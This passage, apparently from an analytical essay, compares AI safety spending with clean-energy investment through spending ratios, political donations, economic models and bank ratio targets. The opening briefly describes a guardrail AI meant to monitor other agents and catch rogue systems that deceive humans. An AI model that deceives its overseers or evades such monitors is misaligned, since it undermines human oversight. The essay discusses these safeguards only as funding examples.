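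In that role, Scientist AI is a safeguard. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes it mainly that way, as an "AI babysitter for other AIs", and the guardrail is the more immediate of its two uses. LawZero's funding therefore arguably belongs with other safety spending, and the substitute ratio for AI may be close to zero.

Both uses could become very expensive. Bengio thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He hopes a successful demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. If he is right that the guardrail must be this smart, its cost will rise as developers spend more on training. Most safeguards don't become more expensive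 in this way. For example, repairing a pipeline costs the same however many new wells the industry drills elsewhere.

### Political money in the 2026 elections

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation who spend money on the 2026 US elections are competing to influence who sits in Congress, and one side can lose when the other wins.

The largest industry group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates. It favours rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). By April, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, they told Axios for *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The non-profit Public First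 Action, which campaigns for AI safety and stronger oversight, gave its total as $80 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

These totals give a ratio of about 1:1.75, which is much closer to parity than any ratio of AI safety spending to developers' total spending. The industry spends very little on politics compared with what it spends on building AI, so a few large donors can come close to matching its political budget.

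The ratio is still rough because each group announced its own total, more than two months apart, and Leading the Future is not the industry's only group. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that industry-backed groups had raised hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. If the industry's total were $300 million, the ratio would be 1:3.75.

Adding up every group's receipts would count some money twice, because some groups fund others. Leading the Future transferred $10 million to each of two affiliates in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and Public First Action also funds its own super PACs. Some linked non-profits don't have to name their donors, which makes such transfers harder to trace.

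Comparing cash in the bank makes the safety side look much weaker. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports balances of nearly $315,000 for Public First Action's Republican super PAC and nearly $400,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a new group with support from technology workers. A low balance may only mean that a group has already spent its money, so funds raised are the better basis for a ratio.

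Donors are also hard to sort into sides. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, a quarter of the group's total, while spending about $52 billion in 2026, much of it on making AI more capable. The donation counts as mitigating spending because of what it pays for, even though Anthropic is one of the companies the group wants to regulate.

The two sides opposed each other directly in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-sponsored a law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Super PACs tied to investors in OpenAI spent heavily against him, according to WYSU (2026), and he lost. But both sides have mostly backed candidates who won their primaries, so they can't often have been competing over the same seat. For instance, Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress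 who already support its aims, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). One side's spending directly opposes the other's only when both are spending on the same race or bill.

In energy, the comparable contest is between climate groups that lobby for limits on emissions and fossil fuel companies that lobby against them. The 1.8:1 clean-to-fossil ratio excludes this lobbying because the IEA counts only capital spending on assets. An oil company could therefore double its lobbying budget without changing the ratio.

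A ratio for climate lobbying would raise the same problem as Anthropic's donation. Solar and wind companies lobby for subsidies that would increase their profits, and some of those subsidies would also cut emissions. Sorting the money by what it pays for would put lobbying for the emission-cutting subsidies on the climate side, whatever the motive.

### Research with research

Mismatched kinds of spending can distort a ratio as much as mismatched relations can. The clean-to-fossil ratio leaves out research, but most AI safety spending is research.

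Government budgets allow a comparison of clean energy research with fossil fuel research. Governments spent $53 billion on energy research and development in 2024 and $49 billion in 2025, according to the IEA. In the countries for which the IEA has a breakdown, fossil fuels received an average of 5.7% of public energy research spending in 2024. If everything else counts as clean, the ratio is about 16.5:1, around nine times the ratio for capital investment. That definition of clean is generous, since it includes grids and some hydrogen research, and hydrogen can be made from natural gas. If a third of the non-fossil spending were not clean, the ratio would still be 11:1.

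Company research is harder to divide. Energy supply companies spent $77 billion on research in 2025, including $20 billion by companies in the grid business. When a company works in several sectors and doesn't publish a breakdown, the IEA allocates its research by each sector's share of revenue. If an oil company earned nearly all its revenue from oil but researched geothermal power, its research would be counted almost entirely as oil research. The figures can show where the researchers work, but not whether their work reduces emissions.

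The ratio for research can be high even when clean energy research is underfunded. Public spending on energy research in the IEA's member countries reached 0.1% of their economic output in the 1980s and is far below that today. The ratio is high mainly because oil and gas companies can expand production with established technology, and they tend to buy proven equipment instead of funding riskier research.

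AI developers can't do that. Their models become more capable largely because of research and the computing it uses, so research drives a much larger share of the risk. Comparing research with research is therefore more informative for AI than for energy.

The closest available like-for-like comparison is between all AI safety spending, about $2.2 billion in 2026, and the $51 billion that frontier developers spend on computing for research and training ($47 billion) and on pay for capabilities researchers ($4 billion). The ratio is about 1:23, but the figures behind it are rough estimates.

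Comparing only research spending brings AI's ratio closer to even, from 1:94 to 1:23, but moves energy's ratio much further in favour of clean technology. The gap between the two ratios widens from a factor of about 170 to about 380. The comparison is still imperfect because the energy ratio covers public money and the AI ratio covers mostly private money. A purely public comparison would require governments to sort their AI research budgets into safety and capabilities, as the IEA sorts energy research by technology.

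Energy and AI start-ups also compete for some of the same investors. Venture capital for energy start-ups fell for a third year in 2025, to $28.5 billion, while AI start-ups took about a third of all venture capital. The IEA found some evidence that larger investors had moved money from energy to AI. Some of the investment that adds to AI risk may therefore have been diverted from climate solutions.

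### Capital expenditure with capital expenditure

The ratio of 1:330 divides all AI safety spending by technology companies' capital expenditure. A like-for-like ratio would count only spending on the long-lived assets that safety work uses, but safety organisations own very few. LawZero's planned computing infrastructure in Canada is an exception. Safety teams at the large developers use the same chips as everyone else in the company.

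One way around this is to split the cost of each data centre between safety and other work in proportion to the computing each uses. If safety uses 1% of the computing, it is assigned 1% of the cost, and the ratio is 1:99 whatever the data centre cost. If it uses 3.4%, as the high estimate of safety spending assumes, the ratio is about 1:28. The capex-to-capex ratio for AI therefore depends on one unknown number, safety's share of computing.

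The carbon capture ratio of 1:230 needs no such adjustment. Capture plants are separate assets with their own budgets, so the ratio already compares capex with capex. If safety does use 1% of developers' computing, AI looks somewhat less lopsided than fossil fuels on this measure.

### What the companies causing the problem spend on it

The last comparison covers only the companies that drive each problem. Oil and gas companies invested about $23 billion in low-emissions technologies in 2025, close to 4% of their capital expenditure. The central estimate for AI developers' own safety work in 2026 is $940 million, or about 0.4% of their total spending, and the high estimate is 1.3%. By this comparison, AI developers spend proportionally less on reducing the harm they may cause than oil and gas companies do.

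But over half of the oil companies' clean-energy spending went into wind and solar power, substitutes they can sell at a profit. AI developers have no comparable product to invest in, and their safety spending goes mostly to safeguards. Oil companies also vary widely around their average. European majors put 18% of their capital into low-emissions technologies in 2025, down from 23% the year before, while ExxonMobil and Petrobras recently cut their five-year plans for such investment by around 30%. The industry as a whole spent about a quarter less than at its peak in 2023.

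## What each ratio says about the value of an extra dollar

An accurate spending ratio can still mislead a donor, because the marginal value of a dollar depends on how spending affects success. In the simple models below, s is annual spending to mitigate the problem, c is annual spending that drives it, and marginal value is the increase in success per extra dollar of s.

### Logarithmic returns

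The usual assumption behind the absolute measure is that success grows with the natural logarithm of mitigating spending, ln(s), so the marginal value of a dollar is 1/s, regardless of driving spending.

The marginal value of safety spending is still 1/s if success depends on both sides' money, as a supporter of the ratio measure might argue. Replacing ln(s) with ln(s/c) captures that dependence, but ln(s/c) is ln(s) minus ln(c), and an extra dollar for safety changes only ln(s). If AI companies double their spending in this model, the outlook gets worse, but a dollar for safety buys the same improvement as before. The ratio therefore measures how bad the problem is but doesn't help donors decide where to give.

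The popular ratio of about 1:700 for AI compares roughly $1 billion of safety spending with $725 billion of capital spending by technology companies. In trillions of dollars, s is 0.001 and c is 0.725 for AI, while s is 2.2 and c is 1.2 for climate change. The log model gives a marginal value of 1/s, which is 1,000 for AI safety and about 0.45 for clean energy. Under this model, an extra dollar is worth about 2,200 times as much in AI safety as in clean energy, before counting importance and tractability.

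Using the inverted ratio, c/s, as the value of a dollar gives 725 for AI and 0.55 for climate change, a gap of about 1,330 to 1. AI safety looks less exceptional on the ratio measure than on the absolute measure because fossil fuel investment is larger than technology companies' capital spending.

### Contests between two sides

When two sides compete for one outcome, such as a vote, economists often treat each side's chance of winning as its share of total spending, s/(s + c). In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) credits the basic model to the economist Gordon Tullock and applies it to lawsuits, strikes, election campaigns and wars.

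The marginal value of a dollar in this model is c/(s + c)². When s is tiny, this is close to 1/c, so doubling the opposing side's spending roughly halves what a dollar achieves. The figures above give 0.725/0.726², or 1.38, for AI and 1.2/3.4², or 0.10, for climate change. A dollar still achieves more in AI safety, but only about 13 times as much.

The ratio measure was based on the intuition that a billion dollars matters less against a trillion dollars of opposing spending than against ten billion. The contest model has the same implication, so a donor who follows it should be less willing to give to a side that is far behind. Yet people usually quote a lopsided ratio as a reason to give to that side.

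The effect reverses once the mitigating side is ahead. If fossil fuel investment rose from $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, the marginal value of a clean energy dollar in this model would rise from 0.104 to 0.113, because the contest would be closer. Sorokin and Matros (2026) point out in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* that standard contest models assume a leader's effort makes the trailing side's effort less effective. In their model, a leader's effort can make the trailing side's effort more effective, so this pattern comes partly from the choice of formula.

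Even in a contest, the marginal value of a dollar depends on the total raised as well as the ratio. Public First Action, on the safety side, reported raising $80 million to influence AI policy, and Leading the Future reported raising $140 million. An extra $1 million for the safety side would raise its share of the combined total by about 0.3 percentage points. If the two had raised $8 million and $14 million, the ratio would be the same, but the extra $1 million would raise the safety side's share by nearly 3 points.

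The AI figures so far mix 2025 safety spending with 2026 capex. The table below uses the 2026 estimates for both. It shows the value of an extra dollar in AI safety as a multiple of its value in clean energy.

| Safety spending in 2026 | Log model | Contest with technology companies' capex ($730 billion) | Contest with developers' total spending ($210 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate ($0.57 billion) | 3,900 | 13 | 46 |
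| Central estimate ($2.23 billion) | 990 | 13 | 45 |
| High estimate ($4.68 billion) | 470 | 13 | 44 |

In the log model, the value of an extra dollar depends heavily on how much the world spends on AI safety. That total hardly matters in the contest model, where most of the uncertainty comes from what counts as spending that drives the problem. A better count of safety budgets would therefore help a donor who believes the log model far more than one who believes the contest model.

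The contest model fits lobbying much better than it fits solar farms or safety research. It also implies that a side spending nothing is certain to lose, but a world with no AI safety budget might still avoid catastrophe. One remedy is to add a head start to the contest formula, as *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) does. If ordinary commercial caution gave the safety side a head start worth $100 billion a year, a safety dollar in the contest with developers would be worth less than half as much as it would be without the head start.

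Hirshleifer proposed another remedy, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' spending. A side that is $60 million behind then has the same chance of winning whether the totals are $80 million and $140 million or $1,080 million and $1,140 million. Hirshleifer thought this version suited conflicts with imperfect information, and most political campaigns are conflicts of that kind. If this version is right, the spending gap is a better measure than the ratio even in politics.

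### Risk that grows with the driving activity

Most AI safety work is a safeguard, so a better model would have one activity create a risk and safety work reduce it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a starting point for such a model in *Life and Growth* (2013), a draft of a paper he published in 2016. In his model, an economy divides its workers and scientists between ordinary goods and goods that save lives, such as airbags. The death rate falls as people buy more life-saving goods, but it doesn't depend on how many ordinary goods they consume.

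Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, adapted the model to disasters that could end civilisation, and added the missing link with consumption:

> δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here δ is the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. C is total consumption, H is total safety effort, and δ̄ is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard rate and how strongly safety effort lowers it. Doubling consumption doubles the hazard rate if ε is 1, and doubling safety effort halves it if β is 1.

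If driving spending c replaces C and safety spending s replaces H, an extra safety dollar lowers the hazard by βδ/s. This matches the three-factor framework, with δ as importance, β as tractability and 1/s as neglectedness. Driving spending affects the result only by raising δ, which the framework already counts as importance.

A donor who replaces 1/s with the ratio therefore risks counting driving spending twice. Suppose AI companies double their spending and ε is 1. The risk doubles, so a safety dollar is worth twice as much. But a donor who doubles their risk estimate and also treats the problem as twice as neglected will conclude it is worth four times as much.

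The ratio could still help a donor who has no separate estimate of the risk. If ε and β are both 1, the hazard is proportional to c/s, so a worsening ratio within a field means the risk in that field is growing. The ratio can't show which of two fields is riskier, because δ̄ may differ between them, and nobody has shown that a dollar spent on AI carries the same danger as a dollar spent on oil.

Whether a safety dollar has become more or less valuable can also depend on the model. From 2025 to 2026, the central estimate of safety spending rose by a factor of 2.1, and the estimate of developers' total spending by a factor of 4.1.

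| Model | Change in the value of a safety dollar, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inverted ratio, c/s | Up 1.9 times |
| Hazard model, with ε and β both 1 | Down about 10% |
| Log model | Down by a factor of 2.1 |
| Contest model | Down by a factor of 4 |

In the hazard model, the growing risk raises the value of an extra safety dollar almost as much as diminishing returns on the larger safety budget lower it. Someone looking only at the ratio would see the growing risk but miss the diminishing returns.

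A stable ratio doesn't imply a stable risk. If both sides double their spending, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). It rises by 41% if ε is 1 and β is 0.5, and falls by 29% if the values are swapped. Risk stays constant at a constant share of spending only if the two exponents are equal, which Aschenbrenner calls a "knife-edge" case.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a more conservative hazard formula, in which risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds a fixed amount of risk. Under this formula, driving spending would add much less to importance than it does when ε is 1.

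*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), a later version of Aschenbrenner's paper, also changes the safety side. In its model, society reduces the hazard by giving up some of the consumption that its technology would allow. The hazard δ is δ̄ × A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that society keeps. Each dollar of consumption given up lowers the hazard by βδ/C, where C is the consumption that remains. If β is 2, raising the sacrifice from 0.1% to 1% of possible consumption makes the next dollar only about 1% less valuable, whereas under the log model the next dollar becomes a tenth as valuable.

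This version suits decisions to leave a risky technology unused. The 1/s rule is more plausible for research, where people can solve the easiest problems first. But the earlier formula implies that risk becomes infinite as safety effort falls to zero, so it is an unreliable guide for fields that spend almost nothing.

Annual spending on the activity that drives a problem may also be a poor measure of total risk. Jones's draft includes a "Russian roulette" model, in which research usually raises consumption but has a small chance of causing a disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if each experiment carries its own risk regardless of the pace, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. Doubling capabilities spending to speed up those experiments would then lower the safety-to-capabilities ratio without raising the total risk, unless safety researchers needed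 the lost time.

They also expect richer societies to sacrifice more for safety, because richer people value extra consumption less and survival more. A donor's money might then mostly bring forward spending that would happen anyway. A comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues instead that fear of losing to rivals can motivate spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. That seems closer to the present situation in AI, where companies and governments compete for the lead.

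### Safety that must keep pace

Safety work might succeed only if it keeps pace with capabilities, which in a simple version means that safety spending must reach a certain fraction of capabilities spending. If the fraction is 10% and developers spend $210 billion, the threshold is $21 billion. Adding $1 billion to today's $2.2 billion then achieves nothing unless other funders supply the rest. If the fraction is 1%, the extra $1 billion also achieves nothing, because current spending already exceeds the $2.1 billion threshold.

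Since nobody knows the threshold, an extra dollar has some chance of being the one that reaches it. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be between 0.1% and 1%, between 1% and 10%, or between 10% and 100% of driving spending. An extra $1 billion then raises the chance of success by about 5 percentage points, from 34% to just under 40%. The marginal value is 1/s divided by a constant, as in the log model, so it does not depend on driving spending.

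If instead every percentage from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the extra $1 billion raises the chance of success by only about half a percentage point, and marginal value is 1/c. The assumption that safety must keep pace can therefore support either rule. Spreading the probability evenly over tenfold steps seems more reasonable when the threshold could be anywhere across three orders of magnitude, but this is a judgement about how to represent ignorance, and no data on AI support it.

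A third possibility is that early dollars make later ones more valuable. In Hirshleifer's general contest formula, a side that spends s against an opponent's c has a chance of success of s^m/(s^m + c^m). If m is 2, each dollar the smaller side spends makes its next dollar more valuable, until it spends about 58% as much as the larger side. AI safety is far below that point, at 1:94, or about 1%.

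With m at 2 and the central 2026 estimates, a dollar is worth 1.6 times as much in clean energy as in AI safety. If safety spending is compared with technology companies' capex instead of developers' total spending, the dollar is worth 19 times as much in clean energy. In the log model, the same safety estimate made a dollar worth 990 times as much in AI safety as in clean energy. We therefore can't tell from the spending figures which cause should get the next dollar without some evidence about how returns change as spending grows.

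A small safety project can succeed alone, which is one reason to doubt increasing returns. A researcher who finds a way to detect deception in a model has made progress, however much the rest of the field spends. Increasing returns are more plausible for efforts that need a minimum scale, such as winning a majority for a law or building a safer system to compete with frontier models.

The ratio would matter more directly if how much researchers learned depended on their share of resources. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that how much an AI lab learns about safety depends on the share of its computing that goes to safety research, rather than the amount.

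### When the market takes over

Clean energy is a substitute for fossil fuels, so it can take their customers. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous, 2012) models this process with researchers who choose to improve either a clean technology or a dirty one, depending on which they expect to be more profitable.

A researcher who improves the more advanced technology starts from a better product and can sell the improvement to a larger market. The less advanced technology's product is scarcer and sells for a higher price, which encourages research on that technology instead. But if customers can switch easily between clean and dirty products, the better starting point and larger market matter more than the higher price, and the leading technology attracts still more research.

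An economy that starts with better dirty technology will therefore keep improving it unless governments intervene. A carbon tax and subsidies for clean research can redirect research toward clean technology. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, private researchers will continue to improve it without subsidies, so the support can be temporary. Waiting makes the switch more expensive because dirty technology keeps improving.

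A dollar of support is most valuable when it helps clean technology reach the point where companies will invest in it without support. After that, it mostly pays for things they would have done anyway. A high clean-to-fossil ratio may be a sign that a technology has passed this point. A donor could not see this from the clean total alone, because clean technology attracting the same $2.2 trillion would be more likely to need support if fossil fuels were attracting $5 trillion.

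The world ratio of 1.8:1 is still a crude signal. The model's turning point depends on which technology is more profitable to improve, but the ratio counts all investment, including projects that depend on subsidies. The IEA attributes part of the recent fall in renewable power spending to policy changes in China and the United States, which suggests that the market wouldn't yet fund all of this spending without government support.

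Ratios for particular technologies and regions are more useful than the world ratio. Clean electricity probably needs less help in advanced economies, where the ratio is 12:1, than in emerging economies outside China, where it is 2:1. Carbon capture has no natural market, so the rise in the world ratio does not help it. A climate donor could use these narrower ratios to avoid paying for solar farms that investors already want to build.

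AI safety has some commercial support too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells other businesses access to a language model. An unsafe model imposes costs on those businesses, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the seller a reason to invest in safety. Competition among the businesses generally increases that investment. Fines and audits increase it further but reduce profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense.

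This incentive covers only harm that falls on the buyers. It gives a company a reason to stop its model from leaking customers' data, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Better safety work may also make people more willing to use powerful AI, so success wouldn't shrink capabilities spending the way cheap solar power can shrink fossil spending. A rise in the safety-to-capabilities ratio from 1:94 to 1:20 would therefore not suggest that the market was about to take over the funding of safety work.

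### Jones's estimate of optimal spending

Economists can estimate how much to spend on reducing a risk without such a ratio. Platypus Economics, a newsletter, gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. If a life is worth $10 million, airbags are well worth their cost, and the calculation doesn't depend on how much Americans spend on cars.

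Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He imagines a typical person who cares only about their own life and must divide income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best division satisfies this equation:

> share spent on safety / share spent on consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending. Jones starts with deliberately low values. He assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk of extinction, and a value of 180 years of consumption for the rest of a person's life. The product of these is 1.8%, so the United States should spend nearly 2% of its income on AI safety.

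Jones's fuller model lets effectiveness change as spending grows. In the baseline, spending could eventually remove half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP each year for a decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The optimum averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs.

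Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger, so the model does not include AI companies' spending.

Current safety spending also has little effect on the value of an extra dollar in Jones's model. The baseline optimum is about 2,000 times what the world now spends on AI safety. If returns were logarithmic, the next dollar in a field that far below its optimum would return about $2,000 of benefit. On Jones's approximation, the first dollar returns about $3. The optimum is so high because returns fall very slowly. A tenfold increase from today's spending would lower the value of the next dollar by only about half a per cent.

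In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. AI safety would look extremely neglected by both spending measures in those cases, even though the first dollar spent on it would produce less than a dollar of benefit.

These results depend on the assumed effectiveness of safety spending, which nobody has measured. They also apply to a government's decisions rather than a donor's. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, far below the $10 million at which Jones values a life. The poster replied that Jones uses the American government's usual method, which counts only American lives, in order to persuade policymakers rather than to rank causes for donors.

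The calculation values a life at $10 million, whereas $5,000 is the cost of saving one. But Jones's return of $3 per dollar implies a cost of a few million dollars per American life saved. If the same spending protected everyone on Earth, the cost would fall to roughly $100,000 per life. If the risk were also 10% instead of 1%, it would fall to about $10,000. That is close enough to GiveWell's $5,000 that the better use of an extra dollar would depend on the value placed on future generations.

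Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, as Platypus Economics discloses, but he wrote the paper before that.

### Estimating cost-effectiveness directly

Some critics would drop neglectedness and estimate what a dollar achieves. The forum post *is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that spending is a weak guide, even when returns diminish, if other funders are well informed, fairly rational and share the donor's values. Such funders would move money toward the best opportunities until an extra dollar did about as much good in one cause as in another. A cause would then receive little money because it had few good opportunities.

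That condition clearly doesn't hold for either cause. Most clean energy investors want a profit, and AI developers don't bear most of the cost of a catastrophe, so neither group spends its money where it would reduce the most harm. This leaves room for neglected opportunities. The post suggests looking for them by asking what a donor values more than other funders do. For example, a donor who cares about people in future centuries may find opportunities in AI safety that governments have ignored.

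The value of an extra dollar also depends on why a problem is neglected. The test in *neglectedness is not enough* is that something other than a problem's relevance or tractability must explain its neglect. AI safety only partly passes, because companies have little incentive to fund it, but the field is also small because it lacks trained researchers and known solutions, which makes the next dollar less useful. The log model's 990-to-1 advantage therefore overstates AI safety's lead unless the tractability estimate accounts for these limits.

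*Against neglectedness* proposes replacing the assumed 1/s rule with evidence from each field's history. An analyst would compare how much of the problem people had solved at several levels of spending, then fit a curve such as s^D, where a smaller D means faster diminishing returns. AI safety's advantage over clean energy falls from 990:1 to about 31:1 if D is 0.5 in both fields, and to about 2:1 if D is 0.9 in both.

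Annual solar investment rose about 2.4 times between 2015 and 2025, yet a dollar bought more than four times as much solar capacity in 2025 as in 2015, because panels became much cheaper. The log rule would predict that it bought less than half as much. Capacity isn't the same as avoided emissions, and a subsidy may pay for panels that investors would have bought anyway. Even so, solar's record gives little support to a rule that treats clean energy dollars as less useful simply because there are more of them.

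Defenders of neglectedness can reply that direct estimates are often impossible, while spending can be measured at least roughly. Oesterheld notes that multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives expected value exactly under idealised definitions, but that the factors are then no longer useful as quick rules of thumb. A rough rule is most useful for a donor with dozens of causes to consider and no time to study them all, and much less useful for choosing between two causes that people have already studied closely.

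An analyst can compare clean energy projects by the estimated cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide, without using either spending measure. AI safety has no equivalent unit. Nobody knows what fraction of the problem past funding has solved, so analysts can't fit a curve relating spending to progress.

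## Using a spending ratio as a target

A spending ratio may work as a target for a bank or a government even if it gives a donor little information about the value of additional funding. Energy analysts such as BloombergNEF already use one this way. BloombergNEF compares its clean-to-fossil ratio, which counts only energy supply, with a benchmark of 4:1. AI proposals usually set a minimum share for safety, which can be converted to a ratio. For example, if at least a third of spending goes to safety and the rest to capabilities, the safety-to-capabilities ratio is at least 1:2.

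### The 4:1 and 9:1 benchmarks

BloombergNEF takes its benchmark from scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5°C. Researchers build these scenarios by starting with how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit. They then work out which power plants, grids and wells could meet demand within that limit, and what these would cost. BloombergNEF reports that, in these scenarios, low-carbon supply needs about four times as much capital as fossil fuels this decade. The actual ratio in 2025 was 1.09:1.

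BloombergNEF's *Energy Transition Bank Financing Struggles to Pull Ahead of Fossil Fuels* describes the 4:1 target as an average for the whole decade, so each year below 4:1 raises the ratio needed in later years. If the ratio averaged about 1:1 from 2021 to 2025, it would have to average about 7:1 from 2026 to 2030. The magazine Corporate Knights describes 4:1 as a level to reach by 2030, which is a much weaker requirement.

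The IEA's equivalent is higher than BloombergNEF's 4:1. In 2022 its chief economist, Tim Gould, said the ratio would have to rise from 1.5:1 to about 9:1 by 2030 for clean investment to reach $4 trillion, according to Cipher News' *Clean energy investments on the rise*. That figure comes from a scenario in which the energy sector reaches net-zero emissions by 2050. An article on the site Gapp Oil splits the $9 of clean spending per fossil dollar into $5 for clean energy supply and $4 for efficiency and other spending by energy users. The $5 is close to BloombergNEF's benchmark, so the two organisations disagree much less than it appears. Each target should be compared with the same organisation's current ratio, which is 1.8:1 for the IEA and 1.09:1 for BloombergNEF.

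Reaching 9:1 would require fossil investment to fall as well as clean investment to rise. If clean investment rose to $4 trillion and fossil investment stayed at $1.2 trillion, the ratio would be only 3.3:1. With $4 trillion in clean investment, fossil investment would have to fall to about $440 billion.

Both benchmarks are in dollars, so if solar panels become cheaper than the scenarios assumed, a lower ratio would pay for the same number of panels. The 1.5°C limit itself is out of date. The Energy Transitions Commission (2026) says the world has already passed it and is on course for about 2.5°C.

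### Banks that adopted the ratio

By 2025, after a campaign by investors, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Scotiabank and Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) had adopted an energy supply ratio or promised to disclose one. The shareholder resolution at RBC, which appears in PRI's *Disclose Clean Energy to Fossil Fuel Financing Ratios*, asked for disclosure and recommended ratio targets with dates, in line with the bank's net-zero commitment. The shareholders withdrew it, and New York City's pension funds reached a deal with the bank on disclosure, according to Benefits Canada.

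Banks have no standard definition of the ratio. The Institute of International Finance, a trade association, has published a template listing the choices a bank must make, and RBC (2025) used it to explain its choices. RBC warns that its ratio is not directly comparable with other banks'.

One difference is that RBC's numerator includes "decarbonisation" finance as well as low-carbon energy. Decarbonisation finance covers activities that cut emissions in heavily polluting industries, provided the client has a strong enough transition plan, so a loan to an oil company could count as clean.

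Another difference is timing. BloombergNEF counts the financing that banks arrange during a year, while RBC counts all the loans it has authorised at a given date, including money that clients haven't yet drawn. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of clean loans and $10 billion of fossil loans, and a fifth of each expires every year. If it replaces the expired loans with $2 billion of clean loans and $1 billion of fossil loans, its ratio for new lending is 2:1, but its ratio for all outstanding loans rises only from 0.5:1 to 0.67:1. RBC calls its approach more prudent and more stable. But it adds this total to a single year of underwriting, so a five-year loan can count in five annual ratios, while a five-year bond counts in only one.

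RBC published this method in April 2025 without publishing the ratio. That month it dropped its commitment to provide 500 billion Canadian dollars of sustainable finance, after concluding that it "may not have appropriately measured" some of its activities. ESG Today's *RBC Drops $500 Billion Sustainable Finance Target* reports that the bank also cited new rules for environmental claims in Canada's Competition Act, which it said limited what it could disclose.

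Critics doubted that the law was the real obstacle. Jennifer Quaid, a Canadian law professor, argued in National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing* that the standard of evidence was "pretty low" and that about 30 countries have similar rules. A spokesperson for New York City's comptroller regretted the decision but praised RBC for using the ratio internally. BloombergNEF's 2026 list of banks that have adopted the ratio includes JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Scotiabank, but not RBC.

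Most large banks' ratios have barely moved. The ratio at JPMorgan Chase, which arranges more energy finance than any other bank, stayed at about 0.7:1 from 2021 to 2024. The exception is BNP Paribas, which raised its ratio from below 1.4:1 in 2021 to above 2:1, mainly by shrinking its fossil fuel business.

A bank that gives up fossil fuel business helps the climate only if fossil fuel companies can't easily borrow elsewhere. In 2024 these companies raised about 18% more debt than the year before and 62% more from selling shares, while the clean-to-fossil ratio for all banks rose by only one cent per dollar. Other banks may have taken on the business that BNP Paribas gave up, although these totals can't prove it.

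A bank's ratio can also rise by accident. In Thailand and Indonesia, banks' fossil financing fell partly because two national oil companies, PTT and Pertamina, had little debt to refinance.

### Whether a better ratio has meant lower emissions

According to the IEA, clean investment has exceeded fossil investment every year since 2016, but emissions have only now levelled off. The Energy Transitions Commission's figures help explain why. Renewables supplied 99% of the growth in the world's electricity generation in 2025, and output from coal and oil plants fell. But electricity is only a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use. Growth in clean electricity therefore covered 40% of the rise in total energy demand, and fossil fuels supplied the rest.

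At that rate, fossil fuels' share of energy falls very slowly. Suppose it starts at 80%, which is close to most estimates, and total demand grows by 2%. If fossil fuels supply 60% of the growth, their share falls only to 79.6%, and the world still burns more of them.

Growing demand can also raise both clean and fossil spending. In the United States, data centres account for half of all new clean energy contracts and for the largest increase in new fossil-fuelled power capacity. In India, the fastest-growing electricity market among major economies, new clean capacity has met extra demand without displacing coal.

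The other main reason is that the ratio compares what the world builds in a year, while emissions come from all the equipment it still uses. Suppose a hypothetical country has 1,000 fossil plants and closes 25 each year. Its demand grows by the output of 20 plants a year, so it needs 45 new ones. If it builds 1.8 clean plants for each fossil plant, it adds about 29 clean and 16 fossil plants, and its fossil fleet shrinks by 9 plants, or 0.9%, that year.

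The real ratio is in dollars, though, and clean energy usually costs more to build and less to run. If a clean plant costs twice as much to build as a fossil plant, a ratio of 1.8:1 in dollars buys only 0.9 clean plants for each fossil one. The country then adds about 21 clean and 24 fossil plants, so its fossil fleet hardly shrinks. Even if it built no fossil plants, the fleet would shrink by only 2.5% a year unless some plants closed early. The ratio doesn't include early closures, even though they cut emissions.

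Some clean investment also produces less than it could. China wasted nearly 10% of its wind and solar output in the first half of 2026 because of grid constraints.

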